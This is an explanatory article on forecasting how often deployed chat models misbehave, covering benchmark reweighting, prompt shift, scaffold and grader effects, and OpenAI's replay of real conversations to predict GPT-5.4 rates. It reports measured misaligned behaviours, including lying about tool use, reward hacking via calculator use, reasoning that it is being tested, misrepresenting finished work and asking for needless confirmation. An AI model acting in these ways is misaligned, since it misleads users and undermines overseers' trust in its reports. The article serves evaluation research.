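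The 520 prompts are probably not independent either, because writers often produce many prompts from one template. If they come in groups of 25 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the measured rate is $1+24\times0.1=3.4$ times what it would be with independent prompts. The 520 prompts then estimate the rate about as precisely as 153 independent ones would.

Sometimes the test and the forecast count different things. In an example Kaur gives, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response from Claude 2, an early model. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but users receive single responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

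### Correcting the mix by reweighting

If testers know both mixes, they can correct for the difference by giving each test result a weight. With $n$ test prompts, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the model fails on prompt $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, the estimated rate in use is

$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}\,y_i$$

A prompt gets more weight if it is more common in use than in the test. In the example with models A and B, each hard prompt gets a weight of $0.001/0.9\approx0.0011$ and each ordinary prompt gets a weight of $0.999/0.1\approx10$. Applying these weights to the exact failure rates changes model A's rate from 9.0% to 0.020% and model B's from 4.5% to 0.055%.

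The method, known as importance sampling, can work well between similar tests. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it to predict how four CodeLlama models, an older family of programming models, would score on a new coding benchmark. They fitted one statistical model to the prompts of a benchmark with known results and another to the prompts of the new one, and used the ratio of the two as the weight. Without running any code for the new benchmark, they predicted code correctness with an average error of 1.1%. However, most misbehaviour in production is rare, unlike failures on coding benchmarks.

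*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of correction. The outcome for a given input must have the same probability in both settings, and the test must cover every kind of input found in use. If users send an input that the test never included, its test probability $P(x)$ is zero, and no weight can make up for the missing result. This can happen when a conversation involves a new tool or runs much longer than those in the test, even if the user's words are similar.

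Reweighting can also fail when the test covers every kind of prompt, because a few prompts with large weights may determine the result. Suppose the benchmark in the example has 1,000 prompts, 900 hard and 100 ordinary. Model B will fail on about 45 of the hard ones and, 95% of the time, on none of the ordinary ones. The estimate is then 0.005%, less than a tenth of the true rate. If B fails on one ordinary prompt, that adds a percentage point, and the estimate is about 18 times too high. Estimates from many such benchmarks would average out to the true rate, but any single estimate would be far off. In most cases, A would still rank as the worse model.

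Shi and colleagues cap extreme weights to prevent this. The cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it, and here it would reduce the influence of the ordinary prompts, which matter most in real use. Testing more ordinary prompts is a better remedy. Model A fails on one in 10,000 of them, so finding even ten failures would take about 100,000 prompts.

Testers must also know $Q$, which requires access to production traffic. Real prompts rarely repeat word for word, so in practice testers have to sort them into kinds and count each kind. This assumes that a "hard prompt about self-harm" from the benchmark is as hard as one from a user, which is doubtful if the testers picked the hardest prompts they could find. A developer can avoid much of this problem by drawing test prompts from its own traffic and recording how much more often it picked the risky ones. Williams and colleagues suggest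 this approach for rare failures.

### How much real prompts vary

Even a perfect sample of today's traffic may not represent next year's well. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much prompts differ. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. They built 192 pairs of prompt sets, of which 64 differed in time, 56 in user group, and 72 in place. The user groups were based on when people had started and how many prompts they sent a day.

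Their main measure, MAUVE, represents each prompt as a list of numbers, groups similar prompts into clusters and compares how often each set's prompts fall into each cluster. The score is near 1 when two sets have the same mix of prompts and near 0 when they have little in common. Two random samples of all the prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on one set of prompts and responses and tested them on prompts from the other set in the pair. They compared each model with one trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model responded better, with some comparisons ending in ties.

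| Difference between the sets | Average MAUVE | Model trained on other prompts loses | It wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts differed more when they were written further apart in time. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions, while earlier ones were more casual. The very low figure for place may be partly due to language, since they meant to keep only English prompts but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

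The size of a shift was a poor guide to its effect. Prompts from different groups of users were more alike than prompts from different times, but the model trained on the other group lost about twice as often as its counterpart in the time comparisons. This may be partly because both models in the time comparisons had trained on the earlier months, which made them more alike.

These results are only indirect evidence of whether a test predicts behaviour. Seegmiller and Preum studied models that *learn* from one set of prompts and are then used on another. Checking a test would require comparing a single fixed model's failure rates on old and new prompts. Still, the results show that the mix of prompts changes within months and differs between groups of users. Williams and colleagues list world events, new applications and newly connected tools among the possible causes.

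### Surroundings and scoring

Reweighting prompts does not correct for a change in $f$. OpenAI's tests with and without a confirmation policy showed how much a page of instructions can alter a model's behaviour. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds (software that sits between the user and the model). Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a task among separate copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

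The splitting step often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies answered a different kind of question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Some of that gap comes from scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones.

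The effect of a scaffold also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On a test of sycophancy, the task-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and use it to correct another model's score.

The scoring method matters as much as the test set-up. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They gave each benchmark's prompts to 13 open models, then scored every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The five methods scored the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts as follows:

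| Scoring method from | What it looks for | Responses scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Serious violation of a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Across the study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, since it held for only 8 of the 13 models. They also treat each scorer as a single unit, so they can't separate the effect of the judging model from that of its instructions or threshold.

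The choice of benchmark had little effect on which models ranked safest and least safe, but a large effect on the order of those in between. One model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Some scorers classed an explanation of how data breaches expose people as harmful, while others flagged only step-by-step instructions.

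A benchmark score and a production rate are comparable only if the same grader produced both. Otherwise, a gap between them could come from the users, the model or the definition of "unsafe", and a forecaster can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

### What users do next

A fixed list of prompts leaves out what people do after seeing a response. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 2% of the time. A test that sends the request once measures that 2% chance, but a user who keeps asking, up to ten times, has an 18% chance of getting the answer if the attempts are independent. The rate per response is still 2%, but many more users get the harmful answer. Refusals may also lead people to send more hard prompts, which changes the mix of prompts the model receives.

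Testers can have another model play the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which simulated users respond to what the model says, and a grader checks every response, not just the last. This can reveal problems that develop over a long conversation. The users' reactions make the test more realistic, but these users are deliberately adversarial, so they don't represent the mix of people who will use the model.

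Test results also depend on which model plays the user. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, varying the models that played the user and the judge. The model under test accounted for the most variation in scores, and the simulated user and the judge each accounted for about half as much. Switching between reliable judges mostly raised or lowered all scores together, but switching the simulated user also changed the gaps between the tested models. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores are comparable only when the scenarios, instructions, simulated user, judge and settings all stay the same. An organisation that wants to apply such scores to its own service must separately show that the test resembles that service.

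### Why testers use hard prompts anyway

Hard prompts let testers compare models under stress without running many tests. In the example, 1,000 hard prompts would produce about 100 failures from model A and 50 from model B, a clear difference. Getting 100 failures from A in ordinary traffic would take about 500,000 prompts. Easy tests also stop being useful as models improve. OpenAI adopted its current set of hard prompts because recent models had nearly perfect scores on the earlier set.

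Prompts written for a test also reach severe cases that a sample of ordinary traffic would probably miss. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method for building test sets that meet two conflicting requirements: they must reflect how real users write, including their unclear requests, and contain enough high-risk prompts to give meaningful results. The method combines real prompts with expert-written ones for situations users rarely bring up, and fills the remaining gaps with synthetic prompts. About 65% of the set stays the same from one round to the next so that scores can be compared over time.

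A low share of hard prompts in today's traffic may not stay low. If a working jailbreak spread widely, that share could rise, and model B's better record on hard prompts would matter more.

The way testers choose hard prompts can make a comparison unfair, however. If an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of prompts, but never on the same ones, a test set made from the old model's failures would give the old model a failure rate of 100% and the new one 0%, although they are equally safe in use. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says it expects older models to score lower on its fixed jailbreak test because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. Half of those attacks came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but it does not remove the older models' disadvantage.

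A narrow group of prompts can also distort a test's result. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for safety on hard prompts about hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

OpenAI states that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average production traffic, and the Astra card gives a similar caveat about its tests for users under 18. GPT-5.5 gave disallowed answers to 17.8% of the hard prompts about harassment, but OpenAI estimated a rate of about 0.056% from a representative sample of conversations. This gap is similar to GPT-5.1's on hate.

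## Can replaying real conversations forecast how often a new model misbehaves?

A developer that already has a model in use can test the next one by replaying users' recent conversations instead of guessing what people will ask. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They checked its forecasts against production traffic, which none of the studies of questionnaires and benchmarks did.

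### The five steps

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is the candidate model.

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest. What remains is a prefix.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next response to each prefix, in a set-up that imitates the product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
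4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and counts how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the team runs the same graders on its production traffic and compares the two rates.

For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked whether a museum is open on Mondays. GPT-5.4 is given the conversation up to that question, including GPT-5.2's plan, and writes its own answer. If it claims to have checked the museum's website when it hasn't, the grader counts that as lying about tools.

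Replaying real conversations addresses both reasons a test can give the wrong rate. The prompts come from real users, so testers don't have to choose the mix. The closer the set-up is to the product, the more likely the model is to respond as it would in use. To cover more situations, the team can replay more conversations instead of writing new tests.

The main simplification is that GPT-5.4 writes only one response per conversation, after earlier responses written by GPT-5.2. The simulation therefore can't capture conversations that gradually go wrong through GPT-5.4's repeated behavior, or users changing their requests as they get used to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

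### The conversations and the behaviours

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the team used the conversations.

Besides company accounts, coding traffic and conversations with attachments, the team left out OpenAI's own employees, chats in ChatGPT's temporary mode, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose those privacy settings to discuss something sensitive, so the rate of misbehavior in their conversations could be different.

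Of the 20 behaviours, eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, help with crimes, or responses that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background.

The team compared the simulation with the baseline, which reuses the previous rate, and with the fitted line, which converts scores on hard prompts into production rates. The fitted line covers only nine kinds of disallowed content.

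The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the outcomes existed. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which it finalized its forecasts before looking at the production rates.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The table gives rates per 100,000 responses, starting with the behaviours whose actual rate changed most. The last column shows whether the simulation or GPT-5.2's rate was closer to the outcome.

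| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
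| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Previous rate |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Simulation |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Simulation |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | Previous rate |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Previous rate |
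| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | Previous rate |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | Simulation |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Previous rate |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Previous rate |
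| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Previous rate |

The simulation's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A forecast based on GPT-5.2's record would have shown no change. The simulation also correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would ask for needless confirmation much less often.

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation and the previous-rate baseline both have a median error of about 1.5. The simulation came within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 behaviours, and the baseline for 13. But the simulation was once wrong by a factor of 21, while the baseline was never wrong by more than a factor of six. All five of the simulation's errors larger than a factor of two were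 underestimates, which are more worrying than overestimates in a safety forecast.

The simulation was closer than the baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference to a fixed bias in their pipeline. If a simulation is typically off by a factor of 1.5 for reasons unrelated to the new model, it can't beat a forecast of no change when the true change is 10%.

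The correlation between predicted and actual rates, on a log scale, was 0.91 over 60 pairs of behaviour and release. However, even a forecast of no change can easily produce a correlation that high.

### Why "92% accurate" is misleading

The most widely shared result is that the simulation usually predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Nine kinds of disallowed content and three changes of model give 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right for 84% of the changes that large.

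gentic.news' *OpenAI DeploymentSim predicts GPT-5 errors 92% of the time pre-launch*, an AI-generated news article, turns this into a claim about predicting errors. But the 92% is not the share of errors that the method foresaw, and it doesn't measure how close the predicted rates were. The forecast for extremist content in GPT-5.4 counts as correct because the simulation predicted a rise, although the actual rate was 3.5 times the predicted one.

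The figure also leaves out the 14 smaller changes, of which the simulation got 8 right and the hard prompts got 9. Across all 27 cases, the full set a developer faces before release, the simulation got 20 right, or 74%.

Thirteen cases are also very few. Even if they were independent, a score of 12 out of 13 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 64% to almost 100%. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team hadn't seen the outcomes. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right. Across all nine kinds of content for GPT-5.4, including those with small changes, each method got seven right.

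The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases. Two concern help with violent wrongdoing, where the hard prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction. The other three are the ties on extremism, where the hard prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 out of 10. The simulation still looks better, but by much less than the original 92% to 54%.

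### The registered tests

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, the team registered its forecasts and statistical tests on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers can record their plans. This prevented the team from later choosing whichever test favoured its method.

The first test compared the accuracy of the simulation with that of the previous-rate baseline, using the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) over the 20 behaviours. The simulation scored better on 11 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse, so the data did not support the hypothesis that it was more accurate. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that about two-thirds of the possible sign flips would have given a result at least as good for the simulation.

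The result of this test depended largely on three behaviours. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, but its loss on fabricated facts was slightly larger than that gain, and it also did worse on calculator hacking.

The second test compared the simulation with the forecast from hard prompts. The simulation scored better on 6 of 9 behaviours and on average (p = 0.047). That p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues caution against calling the result confirmatory because they corrected the hard-prompt forecast after seeing the outcomes.

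The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, it made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts without changing the behaviours, the measurement period or the tests. It first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so it made the final forecasts without having seen them, but more than a month after people had started using the model. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the revision.

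Williams and colleagues place the March registration before the release of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI dated the model's system card 5 March. The measurement period was to start seven days after release and began on 12 March, which also suggests a release on the 5th. The discrepancy matters little in practice, since even a registration on 6 March would have come well before the measurement period.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its own registered figures. One was a programming error that had made the hard-prompt forecast look worse than it was. The other was a typing error in the previous-rate baseline, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

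| Forecasts | Better than previous rate | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The typing error accounts for the whole change in the first comparison from the April version to the final one. The mistyped forecast of 74 made the baseline appear to underestimate fabricated facts by a factor of more than four. This added about 220 per 100,000 responses to the baseline's NLL for that behaviour, or 11 to its average over 20 behaviours. Correcting the error turned the simulation's average advantage of 7.8 into a disadvantage of 3.2. The team deserves credit for publishing both corrections, since both weakened the case for its method.

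The hard-prompt forecast was also a weak baseline. Sexual content, extremism and help with non-violent wrongdoing account for 97% of the simulation's advantage over it. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero, so there were no real differences to fit the line to.

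Using GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast would have beaten the hard prompts by about 95% of the simulation's margin. So the second test mostly shows that scores on hard prompts are poor estimates of production rates. It provides much less evidence about whether replaying conversations is worthwhile for a developer that already knows the previous model's rates.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic rather than to search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means getting credit in training without doing what the credit was for. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

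Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write new responses in old GPT-5 conversations, then ran their automated audit on those responses. The audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Replaying old conversations can reveal misbehaviour that the old model never showed, because the new model writes the responses.

However, the team already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this check, and the behaviour was fairly common. It was also the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in these releases, so the team could not test the audit on anything else. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. The audit after release found none, though that result depends on how well the audit detects them.

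The forecast of how often calculator hacking would occur was much less accurate. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, a drop of about 85%, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain the gap, because the actual rate is based on about 250 cases in a sample of 700,000.

An audit can find a behaviour even if the simulation triggers it far less often than the product does, as long as there are enough clear examples to notice a pattern. A forecast of the behaviour's rate is accurate only if the simulation triggers it equally often. Matching the rate is especially hard when the behaviour is misusing a tool, since a small difference in how the tool works or how the system presents it could change what the model does.

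### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask GPT-5.4 different things from what they asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulated environment differs from the product. Williams and colleagues ran one more simulation after the release to separate these causes. In it, GPT-5.4 responded to prefixes from its own production traffic.

Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 responds to GPT-5.2's prefixes, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for the simulated rate on its own prefixes, and $r(5.4)$ for its realised rate. Then

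$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first factor on the right is the effect of using old prefixes, because both of its rates use the same model and simulated environment. The second factor is the effect of simulating the environment, because its prefixes come from the same traffic as the realised rate.

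The two factors can cancel. If old prefixes make a rate 1.5 times too high and the environment makes it 1.5 times too low, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

The largest errors came from the environment, not from the change in users' requests, which nobody can observe before release. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 out of the 21.

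Williams and colleagues suspect that the worst errors arose mainly because they generated the simulated responses with a different sampling system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, so if they are right, those errors should shrink in later forecasts. But tool use will still be hard to simulate, because the result of a web search depends on when the model runs it.

The finding about prefixes is also limited because all four models are chat models in one series, released a few months apart. A model with quite new abilities might attract quite different requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold for such a model.

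A developer can estimate the environment's effect before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates it knows. For example, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. However, the same adjustment would have improved the forecasts for only four of the nine kinds of disallowed content in this comparison. The environment can affect the old and new models differently, and calculating the adjustment from small counts adds noise.

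### Rates that move during a deployment

The realised rate also changes during a model's deployment. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behaviour's rate varied more within one model's deployment than between models, but for the quarter of behaviours with the most variation, the rate varied more between models. So a new model explains many of the biggest changes, but an ordinary change in a rate may have nothing to do with the model.

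Updates to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation, and chance probably contributes too. The study has about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over seven weeks, or fewer than 30,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would therefore appear once or twice in a typical week, and chance alone could produce three cases one week and one the next, which would look like a threefold change in the rate.

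The team drew its prefixes from a long period to cover more situations and even out seasonal effects, but now thinks that using only the most recent conversations might have been better. The newest GPT-5.2 conversation in the study dates from 31 January 2026, and the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March, so the forecast used requests that were at least 40 days old by then.

### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

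OpenAI has also published such forecasts when releasing models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. A revised forecast in April, based on a more realistic simulation, was 36.5 per 100,000. The actual rate was 63.4, so the revised forecast was less accurate for harassment.

OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for serious deterioration, and concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misbehaviour. After the release, lying about tools more than tripled, hateful content more than doubled, and extremist content rose more than fivefold. Lying about tools was the most common of the three, but it occurred in only about 2 of every 1,000 responses. Whether the conclusion was right depends on which matters more, the relative increase or the number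 of bad responses.

In April 2026, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to test GPT-5.5 and forecast 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses. The forecast covers what the model itself writes, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in the product, where other safeguards also operate. OpenAI called the pipeline experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. It found these biases by simulating GPT-5.4 on that model's own conversations and getting different rates from those in production.

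The simulation forecast higher rates than GPT-5.4's for some kinds of deception and lower rates for others. It predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI doubted this result because it suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused false alarms. These false alarms might also affect the two models differently. If they did, the error would not cancel out when the models were compared. Fabricated facts also counted most against the simulation in the registered test on GPT-5.4.

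Nobody could later score the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explained that the simulation pipeline had changed so much that GPT-5.5's production rates were no longer comparable with the earlier estimates. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. But OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models in the new simulation, so most of the drop must come from how OpenAI measured harassment, not from a better model.

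A forecast can be checked only if the developer keeps the old measuring procedure, or at least reruns it once after release. Outsiders can't do this because the production conversations are private.

The newer pipeline seems more realistic. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were for rare behaviours, where chance could explain them. The error of the forecast for Sol also depends on how users' requests change, so this test does not measure it.

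For Sol, OpenAI put more weight on the change between two simulations than on the absolute rates, so that any bias shared by both would cancel out. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. Only these two changes passed its significance test, but it accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each behaviour and didn't correct for testing several. With about ten kinds of content, roughly one false alarm would be likely even if nothing had changed. Comparing the forecast with Sol's production traffic could settle which changes were real, and OpenAI has said it will prioritise such comparisons for future system cards.

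## Does replay work with public conversations or with agents that use tools?

OpenAI based its ChatGPT forecasts on conversations that outsiders can't read, so an outside evaluator would need another source. The model in ChatGPT also mostly writes text. To test an agent that edits files and runs programs, an evaluator also has to simulate the computer the agent uses.

### Replaying WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 of them at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. They graded these responses for the behaviours in their main study and compared the results with each model's production rates.

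There was good reason to expect large errors, because the conversations were two to three years old, much weaker models had written the earlier responses, and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. Many of the conversations are also short. In the blog post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the same team, report that about 67% of their sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

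The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. These averages appear to be geometric means:

$$\exp\left(\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left|\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right|\right)$$

A single huge miss affects the geometric mean error less than it affects an ordinary average. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a geometric mean error of 1.75 for the private replay but an ordinary average of 2.6, mostly because of the large miss on calculator hacking.

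By the same measure, the previous-rate baseline for GPT-5.4 has an error of about 1.8. A developer who knows the old model's rates would therefore probably predict better by reusing them than by replaying WildChat. An outside evaluator doesn't know those rates, so even a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of two or three is useful.

WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Predictions based on it about which of two models would misbehave less were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, which is still clearly better than chance.

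Sheahan and Carroll ran a larger version with 19 behaviours and five models, adding GPT-5 and an older reasoning model, o3. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, so if the forecast was 20 per 100,000, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, but some of that correlation comes from behaviours that are common in every model or rare in every model.

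They removed this advantage by ranking the five models separately for each behaviour, once by production rate and once by WildChat rate. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57 across 18 behaviours. Two rankings of five models that differ only in swapping first and third place have a correlation of 0.6. The WildChat rates therefore contain information about particular models that a forecast based only on each behaviour's usual frequency would lack.

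Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1, long after people had written the WildChat conversations, but GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat as in production. An outside evaluator with access to the model could therefore have found it without private data.

### Are the errors larger for agentic behaviours?

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of the behaviours they studied the most relevant to agentic work: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They state that the multiplicative errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours.

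That figure doesn't fit the rest of their post. They give an average error of 3.6 for all the misaligned behaviours, and six of the eight are the ones just listed. A multiplicative error can't be less than 1, so even if the other two forecasts were perfect, the six would average at most

$$\frac{8\times3.6-2}{6}\approx4.5$$

With geometric means, the limit is about 5.5. An error 37 times larger than the others would have to be at least 37. Sheahan and Carroll may have calculated the figure differently, for example without smoothing very small counts, or the figure may be a misprint.

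They also found that the six behaviours had significantly higher "NLL regret", the amount by which a forecast's negative log-likelihood exceeds the lowest possible value. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because being wrong by a given factor adds more regret when the behaviour is common. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the six were on average six or seven times as common as the others, so they would have had higher regret even if the multiplicative errors had been the same.

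In the three-model analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.5 for the misaligned behaviours and 2.44 for all behaviours. WildChat may plausibly still work badly for agents, since it contains few long tasks or conversations that use tools. But the production rates in both analyses came from ChatGPT, so neither shows how well WildChat would predict behaviour in a coding product.

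### Grading without the model's reasoning

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to detect misaligned behaviours such as fabricating facts. Both analyses therefore included a version in which the grader saw only what an outsider could see.

| Average error for misaligned behaviours | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
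| Sheahan and Carroll (the same models, o3 and GPT-5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |

In a footnote, Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences between their figures and the paper's to the additional models. If the additional models fully explain the differences, the average error for o3 and GPT-5 must have been between about 5 and 6. WildChat would then have worked worst for the two oldest models, whose users were closest in time to WildChat's. The age of WildChat's conversations may therefore not be the main problem.

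In both analyses, hiding the reasoning made the forecasts only a little worse on average, and in the three-model version the difference could be due to chance. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a grader given only a confident answer can't easily tell whether the model had doubts.

An outside evaluator would have other disadvantages that these tests didn't include. OpenAI ran the models on WildChat with its production safety systems and used graders it had already validated. An outsider who uses the model through the API won't have ChatGPT's exact setup and must write their own grading instructions. They also can't forecast the model's behavior before release unless the developer gives them early access.

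### Ranking models from different laboratories

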